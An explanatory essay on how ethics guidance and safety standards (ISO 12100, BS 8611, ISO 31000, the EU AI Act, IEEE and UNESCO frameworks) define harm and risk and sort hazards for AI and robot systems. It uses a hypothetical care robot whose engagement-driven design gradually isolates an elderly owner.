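# Risk assessment for autonomous and intelligent systems: how ethics guidance and safety engineering define, sort and judge risk

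## Ethics initiatives, safety engineering and the steps of a risk assessment

In a risk assessment, engineers work out, before a product reaches its users, how it could harm someone, how likely and serious that harm would be, and whether the design has to change. Makers of machinery have long done this for physical injuries. Since 2016, a number of professional and public bodies have asked the designers of robots and AI systems to do it for other harms as well, such as a machine deceiving its user, recording a child's conversations, or turning down loan applicants from a particular neighbourhood. These ethics initiatives took much of their vocabulary from safety engineering, the discipline of finding, reducing and documenting the ways a technical system can cause harm.

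The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also writes technical standards such as Wi-Fi, uses the term "autonomous and intelligent systems", or A/IS. *Ethically Aligned Design*, its main work of ethics guidance, says in a note that it avoids the "vague term" AI where it can, so that designers will apply ethical considerations as broadly as possible. It counts care robots and driverless cars as A/IS, along with software that has no body, such as medical diagnosis programs, personal assistants and chatbots. People build all of these systems to reduce the need for human intervention. One set of terms therefore has to cover systems that do harm in quite different ways, since a welding robot can break an arm and a chatbot cannot.

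### The loop that safety engineers use

ISO 12100, the International Organization for Standardization's reference text for machinery, defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health" and a hazard as a potential source of harm (ISO, 2010). An industrial robot arm that swings through a space where a person could stand is a hazard even if nobody has ever stood there. Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with its severity if it does. A fence around the arm lowers the probability but not the severity, because the arm could still injure anyone who got past the fence just as badly. A lighter, slower arm lowers the severity. The risk that remains after such measures is called residual risk, and a technician who has to go inside the fence for repairs still faces some. Standards bodies disagree about which kinds of damage count as harm, and ISO 12100 leaves out damage to pets, property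 and the environment.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a companion guide for people who write standards, splits the probability of harm further, into how much a person is exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether the person can avoid or limit the harm. (IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission, ISO's sister body for electrical technology.) The guide also explains that all products carry some risk, so engineers use "safe" to mean only that no intolerable risk is left, while the public tends to take it as a promise of protection from every hazard. ISO/IEC would therefore rather have manufacturers write "protective helmet" than "safety helmet".

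ISO 12100 prescribes five actions in a fixed order, and designers go round them again as often as they need to. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, OSHA, which regulates workplace safety, publishes a version for industrial robots that makes checking the measures a step of its own. For an arm on a factory floor, ISO's five actions and OSHA's added check look like this:

1. Define the system and its use. The team writes down what the arm is for, how far it can reach, who works near it, and how people might predictably misuse it.
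2. Identify the hazards. The team lists every task that brings a worker near the arm, and next to each task its hazards, such as a hand crushed against a fixture, a workpiece flying out of a failed gripper or an electric shock.
3. Estimate the risk. For each pair of task and hazard, the team rates how bad the injury could be, how often the worker is exposed, and whether the worker could get out of the way.
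4. Judge the risk. The team decides whether it is already low enough.
5. Reduce the risk. Designers change the machine itself if they can. Failing that, they add guards, for instance a light curtain that stops the arm when a person breaks its beam. Warnings and training come last.
6. Check again. The team asks whether the measures work and whether they have created hazards of their own, and if the answer is unsatisfactory it goes back round.

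ISO calls only the first four steps "risk assessment" and the fifth "risk reduction", but most people use "risk assessment" for the whole loop.

Much of the skill lies in the first two steps, because the team has to assess the machine in its particular location, with its particular work and the people around it. OSHA gives several examples. If the arm stands under a ceiling lamp, somebody will eventually climb up to change the bulb, so the assessment has to include that task even though it is unrelated to the robot's job. Two identical arms in the same plant each need their own assessment, because one may stand next to a wall and the other next to a walkway. Even a robot that lifts only three kilograms and looks harmless can be used in a very dangerous application.

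The loop continues after installation. OSHA tells employers to watch the work as it happens. If a protective measure fails, or workers have stopped following it, the employer should halt the job, correct the assessment and retrain the workers before the job resumes.

ISO requires designers to assume that a hazard will eventually lead to harm if nobody acts on it. It also forbids them to treat a clean accident record as a sign of low risk. The second rule is important for new kinds of product, which have a clean record because they are new. When aims conflict, ISO ranks the safety of the machine first, then its ability to do its job, then its usability, and finally its cost.

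The loop can be applied to more than moving parts. A designer could use it to assess a robot teddy bear that listens to a child and answers, asking what the bear is for, who will use it, what could go wrong and what to do about it. But ISO 12100 defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, so a leaked recording of the child's voice would not count as harm, and the microphone would not count as a hazard. The home is also a harder setting than the workplace. ISO/IEC point out that an employer can train workers and make them wear protective equipment, while a manufacturer cannot require either of a family at home.

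### The bodies that write ethics guidance

Two organisations began to extend the procedure in April 2016. One was the British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, which published *BS 8611:2016* (2016), a guide to the ethical design and use of robots, on 30 April. A revised edition, BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023), replaced it in March 2023. The new edition describes ethical hazards as broader than physical ones because they also include psychological and social hazards. Physical hazards still count as ethical hazards, since a machine that might hit people also frightens them.

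BSI adopted the method of safety engineering as well as its vocabulary. The trade article *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), a clause-by-clause account of the first edition, reports that designers are to apply the principles of ISO 12100 to all hazards, including ethical ones. The guide recommends an "inherently ethical" design, the counterpart of the inherently safe design a machinery engineer would look for, and safeguards where that is impracticable. A four-page table lists examples of ethical hazards with the risks they create, ways to reduce those risks and ways to check the result. The article describes the guide as groundbreaking, but in places more like a draft than a finished standard.

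IEEE launched an ethics programme in April 2016, now called the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems. Its original name included "AI", as Alan Winfield recalled in Robohub's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016). Winfield, a roboticist at UWE Bristol who co-chaired the committee on general principles, wrote that most earlier efforts in robot ethics had been national. The IEEE group met mostly by phone, let anyone apply to join, and brought in philosophers, lawyers, social scientists and diplomats as well as engineers.

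More than 100 people wrote the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, which appeared in December 2016 as a request for comments and drew over 200 pages of responses. By the second draft, in December 2017, the group had grown to more than 250 people and the document from eight sections to thirteen. The first full edition, published in 2019, rests on eight general principles: human rights, well-being, people's control over their own data, effectiveness, transparency, accountability, awareness of misuse, and competence. IEEE states under the first principle that human rights should be part of the ethical risk assessment of autonomous and intelligent systems. The edition omits three chapters because of timing, including one on artificial superintelligence.

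Alongside the book, members of the initiative proposed technical standards, which IEEE numbers from 7000 upwards. By the time of the second draft IEEE had approved eleven such projects, on subjects that included transparency, algorithmic bias, children's data and "nudging", meaning design that steers a user's behaviour or emotions. They have moved slowly. IEEE 7000-2021 sets out a process for dealing with ethical concerns during design, and in the announcement carried by Business Wire, IEEE recommended it from the earliest stage, when a team is still exploring a concept. The bias project became a standard, IEEE 7003-2024, some seven years after the initiative had put it on its list. A standard on emulated empathy, which bears directly on talking toys, also dates from 2024, and IEEE's *PARs Under Development* shows further projects on ethics oversight inside organisations still in progress.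 (A PAR is the form that authorises a new IEEE project.)

Governments and international bodies joined in from 2018. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI circulated draft ethics guidelines that December and named *Ethically Aligned Design* as a major source of inspiration. It published the final version in April 2019. The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which most European states belong, instead drew up a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which it opened for signature in September 2024.

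In 2023, IEEE decided to relaunch its programme as Global Initiative 2.0, with more attention to generative AI and large language models. It also planned a report on moving AI governance "beyond risk framing". On the group's page, IEEE complains that people often misunderstand the engineering concept of safety when they take it from reliability engineering and apply it to sociotechnical systems, where people and institutions matter as much as the machine.

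### Principles, guidance, standards and law

These documents differ a great deal in what they oblige anyone to do, and their titles are a poor guide to it.

A principle names a value that designers should respect. IEEE's principle of transparency, for instance, holds that people should always be able to discover the basis of a particular A/IS decision. The maker of a robot teddy bear could not work out from this principle what to build, but people agree fairly easily on values this general. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022) compared 200 sets of guidelines and policies from around the world and found at least 17 recurring principles.

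Guidance goes further and recommends how to proceed, without setting a pass mark. BS 8611 is guidance, although it is formally a British Standard. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* reports that the foreword to the 2016 edition says the document should not be quoted as if it were a specification or a code of practice, and that no one can claim compliance with it. BSI presents the 2023 edition as guidance too. A toymaker can follow all of BS 8611 and benefit from it, but it would be wrong to label a toy as complying with it.

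A certifiable standard contains requirements that an outsider can check. IEEE runs a certification scheme of this kind, CertifAIEd, with criteria grouped under transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. A certificate shows that a product or organisation met those criteria, but it does not cover hazards that the criteria omit.

Law binds people whether or not they have agreed to it. On its list of industry standards for robots, which includes ISO 12100, the US workplace regulator OSHA notes in capitals that these are not OSHA regulations. The Council of Europe's treaty becomes law for the states that ratify it, while UNESCO's recommendation is not binding.

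Lawmakers rely on standards for technical detail. Under the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, for example, a manufacturer that follows the official "harmonised" standards can presume that its machine meets the corresponding legal requirements. IBF Solutions, which sells machinery safety software, reports that in January 2025 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies to write the standards for this regulation within a year. The firm assumes that the request includes ISO 12100. The revision of ISO 12100 has not kept to that timetable. DIN's *ISO/DIS 12100* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the new text, shows a draft from July 2026 that was open to public comment until mid-September. A voluntary document can therefore acquire legal weight later, which gives designers some reason to care about its wording before anyone enforces it.

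### The order of an ethical risk assessment

An ethical risk assessment follows the same loop as a machinery risk assessment, with more work at the start. ISO 12100 gives machine designers a six-word definition of harm, but the team behind a robot teddy bear must first choose its own definitions of harm and risk. It must then decide which categories of hazard to list, including whether to list catastrophic risks for an ordinary product. Next, the team works through the list for its own system, considering the real users and setting. It looks for hazards missing from the list by consulting the people affected and analysing the whole system. It rates the likelihood and severity of each harm, decides which risks are acceptable, reduces the others, and gathers evidence that the reductions have worked.

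## Choosing a definition of harm and risk

The way an assessment defines harm and risk determines which harms it can include. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that industries, regulators and academic disciplines have each developed their own definitions, so a team designing a robot has several respectable ones to choose from. A hypothetical case shows how much they differ.

Joan is eighty-two and lives alone. Her daughter buys her a care robot with a grant from the local council. The robot reminds Joan to take her tablets, chats with her and lets her daughter look in by video. A year later the council's care worker comes twice a week instead of every day, the neighbour has stopped dropping in, and the daughter visits less because she can see on the app that all is well. The robot has never malfunctioned. Joan is not ill, and she likes the robot.

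People at a meeting about Joan could all agree that "the risk is acceptable" and mean different things by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes five technical meanings of the word. A risk can be an unwanted event, such as isolation. It can also be the cause of such an event, which safety engineers call a hazard, and here that might be the chat function. In a third sense, the risk is the probability of the event, say 20 per cent, and in a fourth it is that probability multiplied by some measure of how bad the event is. Decision theorists have a fifth use, for choices in which the probabilities are known.

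### Probability and severity of harm

*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC Guide 51) also defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and "the severity of that harm", but it defines harm more broadly than ISO 12100 does, adding damage to property or the environment to "injury or damage to the health of people".

Joan's shrinking circle is not obviously an injury or damage to health. It would clearly count as harm only if it made her ill, for example by bringing on a depression. The present wording, from the 2014 edition that ISO/IEC confirmed in July 2025, does leave some room for psychological injury. Electropedia's *harm* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, records that the 1999 edition's definition began with "physical injury". The 2014 edition dropped "physical", but ISO/IEC did not list this among the main changes, so it is hard to tell how much psychological injury they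 meant to include.

Guide 51's account of probability also fits Joan's case poorly, because it relies partly on a hazardous event. There is no such event in her flat, and nobody could name the day she became isolated. An assessor can use a marker as the event, such as the first week without a visitor, but the result will then depend on the marker chosen.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has nearly the same formula. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of the Act's definitions, gives risk as the combination of "the probability of an occurrence of harm" with its severity. The article defines 68 terms, and "harm" is not one of them. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, fills part of the gap. In the text on ai-act-law.eu, harm can be "material or immaterial, including physical, psychological, societal or economic". Joan's isolation fits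 there without anyone having to fall ill. It would still fall outside the Act's category of "serious incident" unless it seriously damaged her health or infringed EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. (The other grounds are death, serious harm to property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.)

The word "societal" in the recital matters because some harms appear only when many people use a system. One pensioner's isolation harms that person, but if ten thousand households buy the robot, lunch clubs close, care workers lose their jobs, and people who never owned a robot have fewer places to meet. An assessment that examines one user at a time will miss these wider effects. *Beyond the individual*, an article on AI's harm to society, argues that European policymakers risk overlooking such harm in the same way, and recommends borrowing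 from environmental law, which protects an interest that belongs to everyone.

Neither ISO/IEC nor the Act specifies how to combine probability with severity, but many risk analysts multiply them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this definition of risk entered risk analysis with an American study of nuclear reactor safety in 1975, and some analysts now regard it as the only correct one. The product does not show how the risk is distributed among people. Suppose a planner must expose either one identifiable person to a 90 per cent chance of death or a hundred people to a 1 per cent chance each. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 for the first option and 1.0 for the second, so a planner who minimises the product has to choose the first, which many people would find unfair.

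Still, there are strong practical reasons to define risk by probability and severity. A team can judge a design change by whether it makes the harm less likely or less severe. Safety engineers already work this way, and EU law applies the same formula to anyone selling AI systems there. However, the formula needs to be used with a broader definition of harm.

### The effect of uncertainty on objectives

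ISO's *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, includes the notes to this definition. Under these notes, an effect is a deviation from the expected and can be positive, negative or both, while objectives can be of various kinds and apply at different levels. An earlier version of the notes, quoted by the research project InterPARES Trust, gives financial, health and safety, and environmental goals as examples.

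The definition does not specify whose objectives these are, but the documents around it make it fairly clear that they are the organization's. ISO (2018) addresses the standard to "people who create and protect value in organizations". BSI's catalogue entry for the companion glossary, *Risk management. Vocabulary* (2022), describes the glossary's subject as "risks faced by organizations" and recommends it to managers, board members and owners.

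Joan is not an organisation, so if the robot's manufacturer carries out the assessment, the objectives are the manufacturer's and will normally include sales and a good reputation. Her isolation then counts only to the extent that it affects those objectives, for instance through a newspaper story about lonely pensioners and their robots. Risk Doctor's *Definition debate continued* (2020), a consultant's briefing, objects that the wording turns effects into risks, and lists what would then qualify: delay, overspending, accidents, damage to reputation and lost market share. Accidents appear there as one of several bad outcomes for the organisation.

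This changes what it means to reduce a risk. The manufacturer could stop advertising the robot as a friend, settle quietly with families who complain, or hire a better press office. Any of these would lower the risk to its reputation, but Joan would not see other people any more often. Positive deviations count too, so her isolation could even appear as a gain if the company forecast two hours of conversation a day and Joan talks to the robot for six.

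The term "ethical risk" can include risk to the organisation itself. In *Risk assessment*, the Institute of Business Ethics (IBE) treats ethics risks as a dimension of organisational risk, alongside financial and operational risks, and looks for anything that could stop an organisation living up to its own ethical values. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, cite a business handbook that goes further and counts reputational risk as ethical risk.

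Reputation can be a useful motive. The computer scientist Matt Luckcuck (2021) warns in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that ethical harms discovered after release can do developers "huge reputational damage" and cost them money. A designer who wants a budget for studying loneliness may get further with this argument than with an appeal to Joan's welfare. But the argument works only while somebody is likely to discover the harm, and isolation at home is easy to overlook.

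AI developers will meet the ISO 31000 approach whether or not they choose it. According to an OECD catalogue entry, ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management, follows ISO 31000 clause by clause and adds annexes of common AI-related objectives and sources of risk. IEEE 7000, the standard for handling ethical concerns during design, also adopts ISO 31000's definition of risk but changes what it applies to. Douglas and colleagues report that it defines ethical risk as a "risk to ethical values", and an ethical value as one that supports a judgement about right and wrong. If a team using IEEE 7000 has recorded "the owner keeps up her friendships" as a value, Joan's isolation is a risk in its own right, regardless of press coverage. If nobody has recorded it, the robot can isolate her completely without affecting any recorded objective.

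How well the ISO 31000 definition works depends on the list of objectives used with it. With a good list, it is more flexible than the Guide 51 definition. It can cover a loss that involves no injury, and because it includes positive effects, the same assessment can record that the robot keeps Joan company and reminds her to take her tablets. A team that uses it should note beside each objective whose it is.

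### The wording of BS 8611

BSI's guide to ethical robot design is the only one of these documents to define ethical harm outright. Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, quote the definitions from the 2016 edition:

- An ethical harm is "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being".
- Any "potential source of ethical harm" is an ethical hazard.
- An ethical risk is the "probability of ethical harm occurring", where that probability comes "from the frequency and severity of exposure to a hazard".

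The first definition is clearly an improvement in Joan's case. It counts her loneliness, if she becomes lonely, as harm to psychological well-being, and the closing of the lunch clubs as harm to societal well-being. She does not need a diagnosis, and the manufacturer's reputation is irrelevant.

The exact wording matters to an assessor because Guide 51 and BS 8611 attach severity to different things. In Guide 51, severity describes the harm, and exposure is one of the factors that affect how probable the harm is. In BS 8611, severity describes the exposure. Severity of exposure does not measure how bad the outcome is. For noise or chemicals it means something like the dose, and for a robot it could mean hours of conversation. Joan, who talks to her robot for six hours a day, has a more severe exposure than a man along the corridor who uses his for twenty minutes, but she still has four friends.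 The man has lost more, because he uses his robot at the time when his only friend used to telephone, and the friend has given up calling.

Read literally, BS 8611 defines an ethical risk as only a probability. A mild irritation and a ruined friendship carry the same risk if they are equally probable. An assessor who follows the text has nowhere to record that the ruined friendship matters more.

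Likelihood, on the other hand, appears in both definitions. An ethical harm is whatever is *likely* to compromise well-being, and an ethical risk is the *probability* of such a harm. Suppose that half of all owners of a robot like Joan's come to see fewer people because of it, and that 60 per cent of those owners are worse off as a result. One assessor counts seeing fewer people as the harm, because it is likely to compromise well-being, and puts the risk at 50 per cent. Another counts only the actual loss of well-being as the harm and multiplies 0.5 by 0.6 to get a risk of 30 per cent. Both can cite the standard, so they can report different risks from the same facts.

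The two assessors differ more if seeing fewer people leads to severe depression in one case out of twenty. The second assessor would record a 2.5 per cent risk of something very serious. The first may argue that a one-in-twenty consequence is not "likely", so for depression there is no ethical harm and no ethical risk to assess. Rare but grave outcomes are a large part of why safety engineers assess risks, and this reading of the definition excludes them before anyone has rated them.

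The phrase "anything likely to compromise" also makes harm hard to distinguish from hazard. If a robot chats so agreeably that its owner stops going out, the robot is likely to compromise well-being, so the definition makes it a harm. A hazard, as a potential source of harm, would then have to be a potential source of the robot. The list of kinds of well-being is also ambiguous, because "psychological and/or societal and environmental" could mean that environmental well-being must always suffer, which BSI almost certainly did not intend. Luckcuck drops the "and/or" when restating the definition.

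The loss of severity is visible in practice. Winfield and Winkle apply the guide to RoboTed, a hypothetical smart teddy bear, and rate each risk high, medium or low. They introduce the ratings as the likelihood of the risk and then label them "risk level". They rate both tripping over the bear and a battery fire as medium. Yet they recommend removing the bear's child-minding function because of how great "the risk and its consequences" are. They took severity into account even though their table had no column for it, but a less experienced team might have relied on the table alone.

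There is no sign that the 2023 edition fixed the definitions. In the first edition they were in Clause 3, according to the contents list in BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016). BSI lists the 2023 changes as updates to Table 1, Clause 5 and Clause 7, plus editorial corrections and renumbering throughout. An editorial correction could still have changed the wording of Clause 3, so a team using the 2023 edition should check its definitions before relying on the old ones.

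Douglas and colleagues raise a different objection, which better drafting would not fix. BS 8611 defines risk by its consequences, but some acts are wrong even when nothing bad follows. Their example is a reckless driver who happens to hit nobody. Similarly, if the manufacturer had designed Joan's robot to start a new story whenever she reached for the telephone, it would have wronged her even if she still rang her friends. One could reply that disrespect is itself a harm to psychological or social well-being, but Douglas and colleagues doubt that this works, because it hides the cases in which an act wrongs someone without harming them.

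### Risk to human rights

One way to include wrongs is to define risk in terms of people's rights. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI requires states to ensure that the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law are assessed, taking into account how severe and how probable the effects are. Engineers also assess risk by severity and probability, but the treaty applies these measures to effects on rights.

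Douglas and colleagues list three ways in which AI can put human rights at risk, and each has a counterpart in Joan's flat. Somebody can use the system to violate a right, as a relative might by setting the robot to turn away her callers. Designers can fail to consider rights at all. Ordinary use can also damage a right unintentionally, which is closest to what has happened to Joan. No treaty gives her a right to visits from her neighbour, so an assessor would have to argue from a broader right, such as respect for private and family life. That argument is easier to make against the council, a public body that cut her care visits, than against a neighbour who lost the habit of calling.

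A definition based on rights protects Joan even if she alone is harmed and everyone else gains. It also covers discrimination and surveillance, which may leave no injury. It is hard to apply when the chance of harm is small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's question of how likely a rights violation must be before the risk itself counts as a violation. If any chance counts, nobody may drive through a town. Otherwise someone has to set a threshold, and Nozick saw no credible place for one in a tradition that treats even the theft of a pin as a violation. KASTEL's *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a project of a German security research centre with Carnegie Mellon University, describes a related puzzle in the AI Act, where "risk" implies a quantity but the fundamental rights the Act refers to call for a qualitative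 judgement. Whether a benefit can ever outweigh a right is a separate question, which a team faces when it decides what to accept.

### Who is exposed, who benefits and who decides

Throwing a brick at a person from a tall building is worse than throwing one without checking whether anyone is below. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a calculation of probabilities probably cannot express this difference. It suggests considering the act of imposing a risk, including who imposes it on whom. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) turns this idea into a procedure.

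The assessor first sorts the people concerned into three roles: those exposed to the risk, those who benefit from it, and those who decide about it. One person can hold more than one role. Next, the assessor classifies the roles in more detail and looks for combinations that are ethically troubling. In the last step the assessor examines those combinations more closely, asking whether each individual gains more than she risks, how risks and benefits are distributed, whose rights are involved and who has power over whom. For Joan's robot the first step might produce this:

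| Party | Exposed to the isolation? | Benefits? | Decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | Yes | Yes, from the reminders and the company | Only whether to switch the robot on |
| Her daughter | No | Yes, fewer journeys | Yes, she chose the robot |
| The council | No | Yes, lower spending on care | Yes, on the number of care visits |
| The manufacturer | No | Yes, from sales | Yes, on how the robot behaves |
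| The neighbour | Yes, she is losing a friend | No | Only whether to call round |

Hansson's scheme draws more attention to the council than any other approach does. The council decides how often a person visits Joan and saves money because she has a robot, but it bears none of the isolation. Under Guide 51, the cut in visits would be background. In Hansson's scheme, it may well be the most important fact in the case, and it suggests a remedy that no change to the robot could provide, namely a rule that owning a robot does not reduce a person's care.

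Hansson recommends this analysis as a supplement to ordinary risk analysis, which is still needed to estimate how probable and how severe the harm is. The table would be the same whether Joan lost one visit a year or all of them because of the robot.

Douglas and colleagues use the same three roles to define ethical risk as the possibility that someone connected with an AI system will "fail to fulfil one or more of their ethical responsibilities" towards someone else. The manufacturer faces an ethical risk because it may neglect a duty, and Joan is *at* ethical risk because she depends on a company that may do so. They pay particular attention to domination, a term from political theory for power over others that no effective rules constrain. In their example, the passenger in a driverless taxi has chosen the ride, while the pedestrian outside has no say in how the car drives. Joan chose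 neither the robot nor its updates. If the manufacturer made the robot more talkative overnight, she would have to accept the change or switch off the device that reminds her to take her tablets.

This definition handles the telephone example well, since the manufacturer fails Joan whether or not she rings her friends. It also leaves out the company's reputation. But it assumes that people agree on who owes what to whom, and nobody has settled whether a robot maker owes its customers any protection for their friendships. If it has no such duty, and the daughter and the council have each done all that could be asked of them, Joan can end up alone without any ethical risk having occurred. The definition also lacks a scale, so a team could use it to find failures of duty but would struggle to say which of twenty deserved attention first.

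### Combining the definitions

The most workable choice for a product team is probably to combine the structure of Guide 51 with the scope of BS 8611. Harm is then damage to a person's physical or psychological well-being, to society or to the environment, and risk is the combination of the probability and severity of that damage. This restores severity to the definition of risk and removes "likely" from the definition of harm. Rights and duties need a separate entry because some violations do no measurable damage, and the company's reputation should be covered in a different document.

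In an assessment of Joan's robot, the team might write, "The owner loses regular contact with people she used to see." They would estimate how many owners this happens to and how much it harms them, and would add Hansson's three roles beside the estimate. If they instead wrote "adverse publicity about lonely users", they would work on the publicity.

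## Drawing up the list of hazards: the categories that ethics guidance emphasises

Few teams write a list of hazards from scratch, because so many lists already exist. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collect such lists in *The AI Risk Repository*, a database that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain. By March 2026 they had extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents, nearly all published after 2020. A team that adopts one of these lists also adopts its headings, which may sort hazards by who or what is harmed, by cause, or by the ethical principle that a designer would breach.

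An example of one hazard illustrates the difference. Suppose Joan's care robot greets her every morning with "I missed you". The robot did not miss her; its designers wrote the line because owners talk to the robot for longer when they hear it. Joan likes the greeting, and it is one reason she no longer minds when her neighbour does not call.

### Lists that sort by harm

BSI's guide has one of the most concrete lists. Winfield writes in *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI* that the core of the 2016 edition is a set of 20 ethical hazards and risks in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. He names deception, loss of trust, infringements of privacy and confidentiality, addiction and loss of employment among the societal hazards. BSI lists remedies beside the hazards, so an engineer can work through the table row by row.

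Deception is probably listed as a hazard because BS 8611 incorporates the principles of robotics that the EPSRC, a British research council, published in 2011. One of these principles is that nobody should design a robot deceptively to exploit vulnerable users.

The four groups mix two criteria. "Societal" and "environmental" refer to who or what suffers, while "application" and "commercial and financial" refer to where the problem starts. BSI lists loss of employment as societal, but it could just as well be financial. These inconsistencies matter little as long as the assessor reads the whole table.

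An assessor who stops at the first category that fits a hazard can miss the remedy that another category would suggest. The robot's greeting, "I missed you", belongs under deception, and also under addiction if Joan comes to need it. A designer thinking about deception will have the robot remind Joan that it is a machine, which she already knows. A designer thinking about addiction will look at how many hours she spends with it, and may drop the greeting altogether. An assessor who stopped at deception would probably choose the reminder, which would not change how Joan spends her days.

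BSI revised the table in 2023 so that users could "better identify ethical risks", but its announcement does not list the changes. The figure of 20 and Winfield's examples describe the 2016 edition, so a team using the newer one should check both against the revised table.

*Ethical Standards in robotics and AI* (Winfield, 2019), a set of slides for a software engineering event, has a tidier scheme with four kinds of ethical harm: physical, psychological, socio-economic and environmental. It sorts hazards by the damage they cause, so Joan's greeting is a source of psychological harm. However, Winfield describes all four kinds of harm as "unintended", so the scheme has no heading for a fraudster who uses the robot's charm to get at Joan's savings.

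### Lists that sort by principle

IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* covers the fraudster under the seventh of its eight principles, awareness of misuse, which requires creators to "guard against all potential misuses and risks" of a system in operation. Each of the eight can serve as a heading for hazards if an assessor asks how a system might breach it. The seventh is the only one whose wording mentions risk, and it covers what people might do with the machine as well as what the machine does. IEEE's fuller discussion of the principle mentions hacking, misuse of personal data, manipulation of the system and exploitation of vulnerable users. For Joan's robot, the list should probably also include a new owner of the company deciding to sell her things through a machine she is fond of.

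The principle's weak point is the word "all". Nobody can guard against every potential misuse, so each assessor has to choose a limit, and two assessors who choose very different limits can both claim to have followed the principle. ISO 12100 sets a limit by asking machine designers to consider the misuse they can reasonably foresee. The phrase "in operation" also draws attention away from harm that happens before anyone switches the product on, such as harm to the people who label its training data.

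The other principles cover different aspects of the greeting. Well-being, which IEEE wants creators to treat as a primary measure of success, concerns whether Joan is better off. Transparency concerns whether somebody could find out why the robot said it. In this case somebody could find out that a designer added the line to lengthen conversations, so the robot can meet the transparency principle while pretending to love its owner.

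IEEE deals with simulated emotion more directly in a separate chapter on affective computing, the field of machines that detect, express or influence feelings. The chapter's summary says such systems should not cause harm "by either amplifying or dampening human emotional experience". An assessor who draws only on the eight principles would miss this warning.

The European Commission's expert group went a step further in 2020 and turned its guidelines into a checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. The list has seven headings:

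- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The group put questions for a development team under each heading, which makes the list much easier to use than a bare principle. One question is whether the system risks creating human attachment or stimulating addictive behaviour. A team assessing Joan's robot would answer yes. The final version puts this question under human agency and oversight, but the 2019 pilot put a similar question about attachment under societal and environmental well-being. A team using the pilot would therefore have approached the same hazard as an effect on society, while a team using the final version would approach it as a threat to one owner's freedom to decide.

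UNESCO published an ethical impact assessment in 2023 to accompany its recommendation on the ethics of AI. It too follows principles, including safety, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency and accountability. But it opens with scoping questions about the project, including whether AI is a proportionate way to achieve its aim. UNESCO wrote it mainly for public bodies that buy AI systems, so in Joan's case the council that paid the grant would fill it in. The council could do so before any robot arrived, while it could still decide that daily visits from a care worker would serve her better. The assessment has no heading for feigned affection. If the council's staff thought of it, it would probably come up under transparency or human oversight.

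### Lists that sort by cause or by output

Slattery and colleagues classify the risks in their database in two ways. They left out roughly one in seven risks because these lacked detail or did not fit their definition of risk. Their causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Each question also has an "other" category for unclear cases.

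The designers of Joan's robot chose the greeting but did not mean her to lose her friends, so her isolation is a human, unintentional risk that arises after deployment. Only about 9 per cent of entries in the database combine a human cause with an unintended outcome, whatever the timing. Intentional human action after deployment accounts for 18 per cent, and unintended results of an AI system's actions after deployment account for another 14. The 74 documents therefore describe deliberate wrongdoing and malfunctioning machines much more often than unintended harm by well-meaning product teams. Slattery and colleagues coded risks as the original documents presented them, so the figures reflect how people write about AI, not how often each kind of harm occurs. The researchers also accept that many risks come from people and machines interacting, which a choice between the two cannot capture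 well.

The other classification, the domain taxonomy, has seven domains and 24 subdomains, arranged mostly by type of hazard or harm. Feigned affection fits under "overreliance and unsafe use", in the domain of human-computer interaction. The description of that subdomain mentions emotional dependence and weakened social ties, which is roughly what Joan experienced over the year.

Other bodies sort risks by other features. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, point out that IBM arranges its list by life-cycle stage and a Chinese standards committee by the source of the risk. These differences make it hard for regulators to compare audits. The three write for Eticas, an AI auditing company that is promoting its own list, but their central suggestion, to distinguish a risk from the mechanisms through which it appears, is sensible. In their example, a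 model can leak personal data by revealing something a person has just typed in, reproducing something it memorised in training, or passing one customer's information to another. An auditor has to test for each of these separately, although all three are the same risk.

The distinction is useful in Joan's case, where the risk is that she withdraws from other people. The greeting is one mechanism, and the video app that lets her daughter skip a visit is another. A team that listed only "deceptive greeting" could remove the greeting, close the entry and leave the app unchanged.

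IEEE's draft P3396, a recommended practice on AI risk, safety, trustworthiness and responsibility, starts from what a system produces. *Developing and Deploying Industry Standards for Artificial Intelligence in Education (AIED)* (2024) describes it as a principles-based framework that examines AI's role in generating information, in decisions and in human agency. A 2025 proposal by Richard Tong and colleagues, written to inform the draft, divides generative AI output into four kinds: perception-level information, knowledge-level information, plans for decisions or actions, and "control tokens", which grant access or direct resources.

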